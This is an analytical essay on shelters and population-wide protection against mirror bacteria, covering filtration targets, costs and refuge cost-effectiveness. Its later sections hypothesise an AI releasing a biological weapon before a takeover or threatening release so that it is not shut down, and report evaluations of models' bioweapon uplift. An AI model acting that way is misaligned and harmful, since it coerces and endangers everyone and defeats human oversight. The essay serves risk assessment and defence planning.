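In *Last Line of Defense*, published the same month as the warning, Ulrik Horn proposed a shelter that people could put up inside a garage or warehouse. Horn had worked on shelters for more than two years and had just started a company to sell them. The design is an inflatable plastic tent with two rooms and an airlock, adapted from "bubble hotels" for tourists. A fan draws outside air through several filters in a row and keeps the tent at positive pressure (higher inside than outside), so air leaks out through gaps rather than in. The fan sits at the inner end of the duct and pulls air through the filters, so a leaky joint in the duct draws in clean air from the tent.

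Engineers measure this kind of protection in log reductions. One log is a tenfold reduction in the number of particles or microbes, so 3 logs let one in a thousand through. Horn's target is 14 logs, which would let through one in a hundred trillion.

The calculation begins with the air that four people need in a year. An adult breathes at most about 20 cubic metres a day, which Horn doubles to be safe. For outdoor contamination, Horn uses the highest counts recorded in dust storms, about 10^7 colony-forming units per cubic metre. A colony-forming unit is a microbe, or a clump of them, that can grow into a colony. Horn assumes that a single unit would kill everybody in the shelter and accepts a 1 percent chance of that happening over the year.

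4 people × 40 m³ × 365 days ≈ 58,000 m³, which Horn rounds up to 10^5 m³

10^5 m³ × 10^7 units per m³ = 10^12 units

0.01 ÷ 10^12 = 10^−14

Most of these choices are cautious, since a dust storm doesn't last all year and the count includes microbes of any species that grew. But 40 cubic metres of air a day, though enough to breathe, is too little to ventilate a room. Carbon dioxide would build up to about 1 percent, roughly twice the usual workplace limit. A comfortable supply would be around ten times larger. If every microbe that enters counts, whether or not someone inhales it, the filters would then need about one more log of removal.

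There is good evidence that filters can come close to this. Gonzales, Elder and colleagues (1976), in *Performance of Multiple HEPA Filters Against Plutonium Aerosols*, tested three high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters in series at Los Alamos, for plants that processed plutonium. Multiplying the highest average penetration at each stage gives a reduction of about 12 logs, and multiplying the worst single readings gives more than 10. The later filters let through a larger share of what reached them, probably because the particles that get past one filter are the hardest to catch. The highest single penetration reading was 0.14 percent, at the third filter. A fourth filter that did no worse would bring the average case to about 15 logs and the worst to just under 14.

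Horn's extrapolation is therefore reasonable for the filter material. It is less certain for installed filters, because Gonzales and colleagues measured each stage separately and excluded leaks around the filters. *Tandem HEPA filter tests*, also from Los Alamos, measured two filters together and found reductions of about 7 to 9.5 logs. Nobody has tested positive pressure to anything like this standard. Horn relies on a cleanroom engineer's opinion and on calculations that a particle could hardly drift inward against the airflow through a hole half a millimetre wide. A footnote to *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10 000*, another version of the proposal, says that the calculations don't properly account for turbulence.

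The materials come to $46,400 for six people, or about $7,700 each.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Filters and ductwork | $3,900 |
| Plastic bubble | $10,300 |
| Water sterilizer | $4,000 |
| Waste system | $2,000 |
| Off-grid power | $12,000 |
| Food for six people for a year | $7,200 |
| One reusable protective suit | $2,000 |
| Hydrogen peroxide generator for decontamination | $5,000 |

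This is a low estimate. It leaves out labour and the well, and the power system is sized for Spain's Mediterranean coast without air conditioning. The price quoted for the bubble is for a four-person model, and Horn assumes a plainer one could hold six for the same money. Horn expected to sell the structure alone, without food or power, for $39,000. When readers objected to an earlier title, Horn agreed that adding up the cost of materials does not show that a shelter is cost-effective.

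Horn thinks a shelter may be most vulnerable when people enter or leave. The best suit Horn found cuts exposure 50,000-fold, or 4.7 logs. Horn says an hour outside requires 7 logs, but at the dust-storm concentration that would still let through about one microbe per trip. Keeping the chance of a microbe getting through to 1 percent would take about 9 logs. Horn hopes to make up the difference with tunnels full of vaporized hydrogen peroxide, adapted from the ones laboratories use to move germ-free animals between cages.

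Water is even harder to clean than air. Near sewage or carcasses it can contain 10^8 microbes per millilitre, so a litre would still contain about ten after heat treatment that cut their number by a factor of 10^10. Horn therefore recommends, as Jebari did, drawing water from an old aquifer. Up to 50 litres of waste a day must leave the tent without anything flowing back. The tent has to stand inside a building because wind gusts can exceed 100 pascals, more than the pressure that keeps the air flowing outward. The food lasts a year, after which the occupants would depend on what they had grown indoors.

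One commenter listed so many ways for the system to fail, including a dead battery and a pinhole, that a few hundred shelters seemed unlikely to sustain a viable population for more than a few months. Horn replied that lifeboats don't save everyone either, and that 70 percent of the shelters working would be a success. That standard is sensible for a lifeboat, but it means the 1 percent in the 14-log calculation describes only the filters, not a person's chance of survival.

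Horn planned to build the first unit in early 2025. No report of a finished or tested one has appeared since.

### Protecting ordinary buildings

Even thousands of bubbles would hold only a tiny share of the population. In 2020, Carl Shulman described how a rich society might protect everyone. Cheap genetic sequencing would detect new pathogens everywhere, frequent testing would stop them spreading between people, and buildings would use some of the protections found in biosafety level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest germs. None of these measures requires knowing the pathogen in advance, so Shulman thought biological risk might be a danger that societies could outgrow.

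The buildings are the expensive part. Shulman put the cost of a level 4 laboratory at $700 to $1,200 per square foot, close to the price of a home in San Francisco. At $1,000 per square foot, housing each person in 100 square feet, Shulman's figure for the average living space in India, would cost $100,000, though mass production might cut that severalfold. Shulman guessed that some rich countries could build such shelters if they had years of warning and mobilized as they did in the Second World War, but they would not do it for a speculative risk.

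Snyder-Beattie's plan of October 2025 relies on protection that people could set up quickly, rather than on the laboratory standard. Three years earlier, Snyder-Beattie and Alley had wanted bunkers. The new plan has "four pillars": protective equipment, biohardening, early detection and medical countermeasures. Biohardening means equipping buildings with filters, barriers and sterilization so that pathogens cannot enter or spread in them. Snyder-Beattie thinks the first three pillars might be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. Switzerland and Finland already have shelters for their citizens, but these would hold only about 0.2 percent of the world's population.

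The goal of biohardening is for a randomly chosen group of people to be able to convert a building within two weeks and get 3 to 5 logs of protection. They might filter the air with household insulation and move it with fans from furnaces. They could disinfect surfaces with hypochlorous acid, made by running an electric current through salt water. Another candidate is triethylene glycol, a vapour that appears to kill germs and to be safe to breathe. American industry already makes enough of it to treat all the country's industrial floor space. Snyder-Beattie calls the household methods speculative and wants someone to test them.

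Snyder-Beattie leads the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In 2026, the team published a list of ten projects it wanted people to take on, which set a target for the household idea. Untrained households following a guide should be able to cut airborne particles at least 1,000-fold (3 logs) and sustain that for at least seven days. In rough early tests, team members using only tape and towels cut the particles that are hardest to filter by about 30-fold (1.5 logs). Bedroom air would need to be about another 33 times cleaner to meet the target.

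*Surviving mirror life*, a manual by a building specialist who has measured air leakage in thousands of homes, explains why sealing a house is not enough on its own. It recommends about 25 pascals of positive pressure and filters that remove 99.999 percent of fine particles. An unsealed house in the northeastern United States typically leaks about 4,000 cubic feet of air a minute in a standard test at 50 pascals, and intensive sealing usually cuts that by a quarter to a third. By the usual rule for how leakage changes with pressure, the sealed house would still need 1,700 to 1,900 cubic feet of air a minute to hold 25 pascals. Furnace and air-conditioning fans deliver 800 to 2,000, and less through a thick filter, so most families in such houses would have to seal off a few rooms and live there. Very airtight modern houses would do much better, but in poorer countries the strongest fan in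 a home may move only 40 to 80 cubic feet a minute.

Engineers also disagree about whether 25 pascals is enough. Denmark requires 30 pascals in its civil-defence shelters, according to Aarhus University, and a Finnish supplier says the figure should be 100.

Sealing even one window can be difficult. In *Sealing my House Against Pathogens*, the blogger chillphysicsenjoyer describes trying to seal a large one in a British flat. Tape would not stick to the brick. Rigid foam board fitted better, but it still had to be attached to the wall somehow, and the fan and filter had not yet been installed. In a crisis, someone would have two weeks to do all this if the warning came in time.

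### Why the targets are so far apart

Horn's target is a hundred billion times stricter than Coefficient Giving's, but cost explains little of the gap. In the discussion under Horn's proposal, one reader expected a 14-log shelter to cost far more than a 3-log one. The reply was that a room with an air cleaner and sealed windows is cheap up to somewhere between 3 and 5 logs, that the next step up is the bubble, and that each extra filter would then add less than 5 percent to the cost.

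The two targets rest on different guesses about conditions outside. Members of the Coefficient Giving team expect mirror bacteria to be scarce in the air of many places, because the bacteria would still have to compete for food and no single species usually dominates. They also doubt that one bacterium would always be enough to cause an infection, since the airways trap and clear much of what people inhale. They want to keep people alive for a year or a few years while others develop something better. They say they are very unsure, and note that the infectious doses of tuberculosis and Q fever are low.

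Suppose a person breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day. The table gives the average number of mirror bacteria they would inhale daily at Horn's dust-storm concentration and at one bacterium per cubic metre, a figure chosen only for comparison.

| Protection | Outdoors: 10^7 per m³ | Outdoors: 1 per m³ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 million | 20 |
| 30-fold (tape and towels) | 7 million | 0.7 |
| 3 logs | 200,000 | 0.02, or one every 50 days |
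| 5 logs | 2,000 | 0.0002, or one every 14 years |
| 14 logs | 0.000002, or one every 1,400 years | Practically none |

At the dust-storm concentration, 3 logs of protection would almost certainly fail. At the lower concentration, a person with the same protection would inhale about seven bacteria in a year, and the risk would depend on the infectious dose. If a single bacterium were enough to kill, that person would almost certainly die. If each bacterium had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an infection, the risk of infection over the year would be about 0.7 percent.

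If a single bacterium is enough to infect someone, a 3-log reduction keeps one person's yearly risk to 1 percent only where the outdoor air contains no more than one bacterium in about 730 cubic metres. Nobody knows the concentration or the infectious dose, and nobody can measure them without the organism. It therefore makes sense to aim for 3 logs in every home first, because a billion people could conceivably achieve it and it would save them in some scenarios. The bubble would work in more scenarios but protect far fewer people.

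### Workers outside and food inside

All of these shelters need electricity. If the grid fails, the fans stop and the positive pressure disappears within moments, so some people have to leave the shelters to keep the power stations running. Others have to supply water and medical care. Snyder-Beattie cites estimates that 12 to 45 million protected workers could keep American infrastructure from collapsing.

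For these workers, Snyder-Beattie favours elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters. They cost less than $50 each, last more than ten years in storage and typically reduce the wearer's exposure at least 100-fold. Forty million would cost up to $2 billion. Against a disease that spreads between people, if an infected person and a healthy one each wear a mask that filters 100-fold in both directions, the combined reduction is 10,000-fold. Against mirror bacteria from soil and dust, only the worker's own mask filters the air, so the reduction is only 100-fold. The worker would then inhale about three times as many bacteria in an eight-hour shift as in a whole day in a bedroom with a 3-log (1,000-fold) reduction. Better masks narrow the gap, and powered respirators reach about 10,000-fold, but they cost $600 to $2,500 each.

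Workers also have to come home, bringing contaminated clothes and shoes. If each lived in a different household, between a tenth and a third of American homes would have someone regularly crossing the barrier. Horn's design includes an airlock, but the household plans offer less protection at the entrance. A bedroom that achieves a 3-log reduction with its door shut may not maintain it with someone going in and out every day.

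Over longer periods, the main constraint is food. According to the Coefficient Giving list, a pathogen of this kind could make outdoor farming impossible for a year or more, and another of Horn's commenters thought hunger was a greater danger than infection. By Shulman's estimate, growing crops behind filters would take thousands of square feet per person, which would cost millions of dollars at laboratory prices. The team's researcher Adin Richards has therefore looked at foods that need no farmland, such as methane-eating bacteria and algae grown in closed tanks. Factories for these foods would take a long time to build, and people would have to live on stored food until they opened. The list therefore calls for at least three major industrial economies to increase their food stocks by a quarter by the end of 2027.

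## Whether refuges are worth their cost, and what AI-enabled bioweapons change

A refuge prevents extinction only if a catastrophe strikes, the refuge survives it, everyone outside dies or fails to recover, and the people inside go on to rebuild a population. The cut in extinction risk is therefore a product of four chances, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

risk reduction = P(catastrophe) × P(refuge survives) × P(nobody outside survives or recovers) × P(refuge's people recover)

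Suppose, purely for illustration, that a refuge costs $100 million, the low end of Snyder-Beattie and Alley's guess. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance of a severe enough catastrophe during the refuge's working life, a 30 percent chance that the refuge survives it, and a 1 percent chance that nobody outside survives or recovers. Assume that the people in the refuge are certain to recover.

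0.01 × 0.30 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.00003

The refuge would cut the risk of extinction by 3 in 100,000, which works out at about $3.3 million for each one-in-a-million cut.

Doubling any of the four chances doubles the benefit, so the most uncertain input matters most. The table varies one input at a time. The ranges for the chances are illustrative. The cost range is Horn's estimate for an "ultimate bunker" with about 20 years of operation, based on the costs of comparable projects.

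| Input | Range | Cost per one-in-a-million cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe | 0.1% to 3% | $33 million to $1.1 million |
| Chance that the refuge survives | 10% to 90% | $10 million to $1.1 million |
| Chance that nobody outside survives or recovers | 0.01% to 50% | $330 million to $67,000 |
| Chance that the refuge's people recover | 10% to 100% | $33 million to $3.3 million |
| Cost of the refuge | $200 million to $20 billion | $6.7 million to $670 million |

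The result varies about 5,000-fold depending on what happens to the people outside, which no improvement to the refuge can change. Beckstead's argument in effect supports the low end of that range. Someone who expects mirror bacteria to kill everyone without filtered air would choose a value near the high end, where a refuge looks well worth its cost.

### How likely extinction is

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, Snyder-Beattie estimated a 1 to 3 percent chance of a biological catastrophe within our lifetimes that would "actually threaten human survival". When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, restated this as the chance that everyone dies, Snyder-Beattie agreed, and later in the conversation called it a chance of extinction.

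A refuge's value depends heavily on which reading is used. If 1 percent is the chance of a threat to survival, people outside the refuge may still survive most such threats, as in the illustration. If it is the chance of extinction, then by definition nobody outside survives. The same refuge would then cut the risk by 3 in 1,000, and each one-in-a-million cut would cost about $33,000, a hundredth of the cost in the illustration.

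In more recent writing, Snyder-Beattie favours the weaker reading, and now thinks that biological threats, even exotic ones, are unlikely to cause extinction directly and that most of the existential risk from biology is indirect. An existential risk is one that could destroy humanity's long-term prospects, whether or not it kills everyone. A plague might kill so many people that the survivors could never rebuild an industrial civilization, or an AI system might use a biological weapon to seize power.

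In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, put the chance of biological extinction between 2023 and 2100 at 0.01 percent, a hundredth of Snyder-Beattie's low figure. Vasco Grilo, in an online exchange with Horn, used their estimate to calculate a bunker's cost-effectiveness. The estimate implies a 0.00269 percent risk of biological extinction from 2031 to 2050. Grilo supposed that a bunker costing $398 million, a figure within Horn's range, would halve that risk. That works out to about $30 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction, although halving the risk with one bunker is a generous assumption.

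Grilo thinks the true cost is far higher. Grilo argues that the same superforecasters overestimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war by a factor of a million, so they probably overestimated the biological risk too. If they were wrong by as much, cutting the biological risk by one in a million would cost about $30 trillion. But even if Grilo is right about nuclear war, that error is weak evidence about disease. The two dangers work differently, and the tournament took place two years before scientists published their warning about mirror bacteria.

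Grilo also doubts that human extinction would be final, because another intelligent species might evolve. Grilo doubles the 66 million years since the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs to get an average waiting time of 132 million years, and notes that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. The chance that no successor appears in that time is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05 percent. This calculation rests on a single case, which nobody could have observed if intelligent life had not evolved. Grilo acknowledges such selection effects but sets them aside. The calculation is least convincing for mirror bacteria, which might kill the animals from which a successor would have to evolve.

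### What the same money could buy elsewhere

A refuge would save almost nobody alive today. In the illustration, a refuge that holds 150 people would save at most 150 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.45 lives in expectation. For anyone who cares mainly about present people, the money is therefore better spent on something else.

Respirators are the obvious alternative. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that cheaper silicone and a simpler design could probably cut the price of a reusable one from about $50 to $10. Snyder-Beattie and Alley's range for the cost of one bunker tops out at $300 million, which would buy 30 million respirators at $10 each for people who have to work outside during a catastrophe. Respirators last about 20 years in storage, so each would cost 50 cents a year. They would also help in less severe pandemics. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think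 tank, that another pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 has about an even chance of happening within 25 years.

If the only goal is to prevent extinction, though, a refuge can be more cost-effective. Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its plan for protecting whole populations could at least halve the worst biological risks, and hopes to have most of it in place for under $1 billion. In the illustration, the chance of extinction is 1 percent of 1 percent, or 100 in a million. Halving that for $1 billion would cost $20 million for each one-in-a-million cut, six times as much as the refuge. The refuge remains more cost-effective as long as it has more than a 5 percent chance of both surviving and repopulating the Earth. Turchin and Green's guess for submarines is 1 to 10 percent, so they may or may not meet that threshold.

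Counting present lives reverses the comparison. If the catastrophe would kill half of humanity, halving its chance would save about 20 million people in expectation. That is an optimistic result for $1 billion, which would mostly protect one rich country. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, the plan would save 20,000 people in expectation, while the refuge would save less than one.

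Early detection would help both quarantines and refuges. If better monitoring cut the time a disease spreads unnoticed from six months to one, a 40-day quarantine would outlast that period, and a refuge could turn newcomers away in time to keep the disease out.

Prevention may have achieved more than any of these. Snyder-Beattie used to put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1 to 2 percent, and guesses that scientists' near-unanimous agreement not to build them has cut it to perhaps 0.25 percent. A fall from 1 percent to 0.25 percent is a reduction of 7,500 in a million, and achieving the same reduction with refuges would cost $25 billion at the refuge's illustrative price. These are one person's guesses about an organism that does not exist. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that releasing mirror bacteria would be catastrophic above 10 percent, but not necessarily above 80 percent.

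Most donors who have looked at the question have also preferred prevention to refuges. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for philanthropists, estimates that less than 2 percent of government health security spending is relevant to preventing the worst biological events. It recommends measures that work against any pathogen and usually ranks prevention above response. The opportunities it highlights include DNA-synthesis screening, protective equipment and early warning, but not refuges.

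People may be scarcer than money. A member of Snyder-Beattie's team counted about 160 people worldwide who work full-time on reducing existential risk from biology. A refuge would need years of a capable founder's attention, and Zhang and Karpur were still looking for a chief executive in 2022.

### AI that helps human attackers

The best AI models now outscore most virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version of OpenAI's model without its usual biological filters scored about 61 percent on a virology test, compared with 21.6 percent for human experts. It beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by about three points on that test but did worse on two of SecureBio's other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability. The scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure its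 knowledge rather than the help an ordinary user could get.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, concludes with some uncertainty that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 can help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, but cannot replace the rare experts who could develop a new one.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results for that model's successor, which was released in November. Teams used the successor in a 16-hour exercise, and graders estimated that their work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Yet no team's plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the successor often mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Mowshowitz agrees that it has not crossed the higher threshold, but doubts that this kind of test would identify in advance the model that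 does. MCNAIR's review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 also notes that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive tests with human participants.

Laboratory trials give weaker evidence of danger, but they are older. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI help and some without. Those with AI did 1.42 times as well, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with both no benefit and a doubling. The models in the trial are more than a year out of date, and experts might gain more than novices.

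Some researchers think such trials give false comfort. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, question how much developing biological weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without a teacher, though making explosives is a different skill from working with living organisms.

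There is also some evidence of people seeking AI's help with biological research that could aid weapons development. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers the eight months to August, includes five such cases, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts. One request was for help with a grant application for research that could have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, so the cases do not establish that anyone was planning an attack.

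The biological cases involved older models. Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* quotes the company on today's models: "we cannot make that same assurance". Anthropic has added stricter filters, but these can fail for ordinary reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering contractor chats, which lasted until April 2026.

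All this makes mass death more likely, but it is much weaker evidence of a higher risk of extinction. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, even the company's higher threshold concerns weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. A weapon could do a hundred times as much damage as COVID-19 and still leave most people alive. Snyder-Beattie thinks that killing everyone might require a pathogen that spreads through the environment, because people can otherwise survive by keeping apart.

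Suppose AI made catastrophes ten times more likely, but all the additional ones left many survivors. A given catastrophe would be a tenth as likely to leave nobody alive outside the refuge, so the overall chance of that outcome would not change. The refuge would be worth exactly as much as before, while a stock of respirators would be worth up to ten times more.

Two possibilities would raise the risk of extinction more. One is that AI enables more people to create mirror bacteria. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that some scientists expect creating them to cost around $500 million, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, an unusually rich terrorist group, spent about $3 million a year on chemical and biological weapons. Snyder-Beattie's nightmare is that researchers stop just short of creating mirror bacteria and AI makes the remaining steps steadily easier. Unlike remote islands, filtered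 shelters would help against mirror bacteria.

The other is a disease that kills years after it spreads, as untreated HIV does. A refuge that changed its occupants every year would almost certainly let such a disease in unless somebody had detected it. The people of North Sentinel Island would be safer because they admit nobody.

### AI as the attacker

Beckstead counted runaway AI among the disasters that no refuge could survive. That is right for an AI that already controls the world's surface. It would have plenty of time to search for bunkers, and even if it never found one, the occupants could not resettle the surface. In the formula, their chance of recovery falls to nearly zero, so it hardly matters how well the refuge protects them.

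Snyder-Beattie is more concerned about an AI that is not yet so powerful. Such an AI might gamble on releasing a biological weapon to weaken humanity before trying to take over, then attack the survivors again. It would not catch the disease, but it would need electricity and working machines, which people mostly still run, so killing too many people too soon could also destroy the AI. If that happened, a refuge might matter, but only if the attack had also killed nearly everyone outside it.

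An AI might also threaten to release the weapon unless people agreed not to shut it down. The formula leaves out this danger because the threat can work without a catastrophe. A hidden refuge hardly weakens the threat. A government with 150 people safe underground would still be bargaining for everyone else's lives, and the refuge can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it.

Protecting whole populations would weaken the threat, because the weapon would do less harm and the AI would have less reason to acquire it. Snyder-Beattie calls this "deterrence by denial", and it works best when the defences are well known. This advantage over refuges is separate from the cost per life saved.

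Mass protection would remove only part of the leverage an AI could gain by threatening a biological attack, and only if the AI were too weak to attack the defences themselves. If defences saved 90 percent of the world's people, the threat would still put about 800 million lives at risk, and most governments would probably take that very seriously. The cheapest plans protect only essential workers in rich countries. Home shelters also need power for their fans, so an AI that could shut down the grid could defeat many of them without a better pathogen.

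### Whether defence can wait for AI

AI can also help defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme, launched in May 2026, that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to the company's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. If defenders get capable models before attackers do, the danger from AI-enabled bioweapons may be less urgent than it looks.

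A more ambitious argument for waiting is that equipment bought now is a crude version of something that will soon be cheap. Shulman imagined a society rich enough to give everyone laboratory-grade protection, and Snyder-Beattie long assumed that this would be possible only after advanced AI had caused an industrial boom. If advanced AI turns out to be hostile instead, respirators may not matter.

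Snyder-Beattie has since changed position. After further calculations, the team thinks that existing respirators and air filters may be enough to protect a household even from mirror bacteria, and that protecting tens of millions of people might be affordable on today's philanthropic budgets. The team also worries about the period before the boom, when AI could help attackers but could not yet build defences for everyone. Some people who train biosecurity workers expect that period to come within the next 3 to 15 years. They argue that an attacker with AI might design a pathogen in weeks, while distributing respirators takes months and fitting buildings with filters takes years.

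Nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more over that period. But faster design does little to shorten manufacturing and delivery. Even if an AI could design a vaccine immediately, factory workers would have to survive to make it, and they would need masks from the first day of the outbreak. The case for acting now is therefore strongest for cheap equipment that stores well. A respirator bought in 2027 should still work in 2047, but a refuge begun then would take years to build and staff, and might open after much of the dangerous period had passed.
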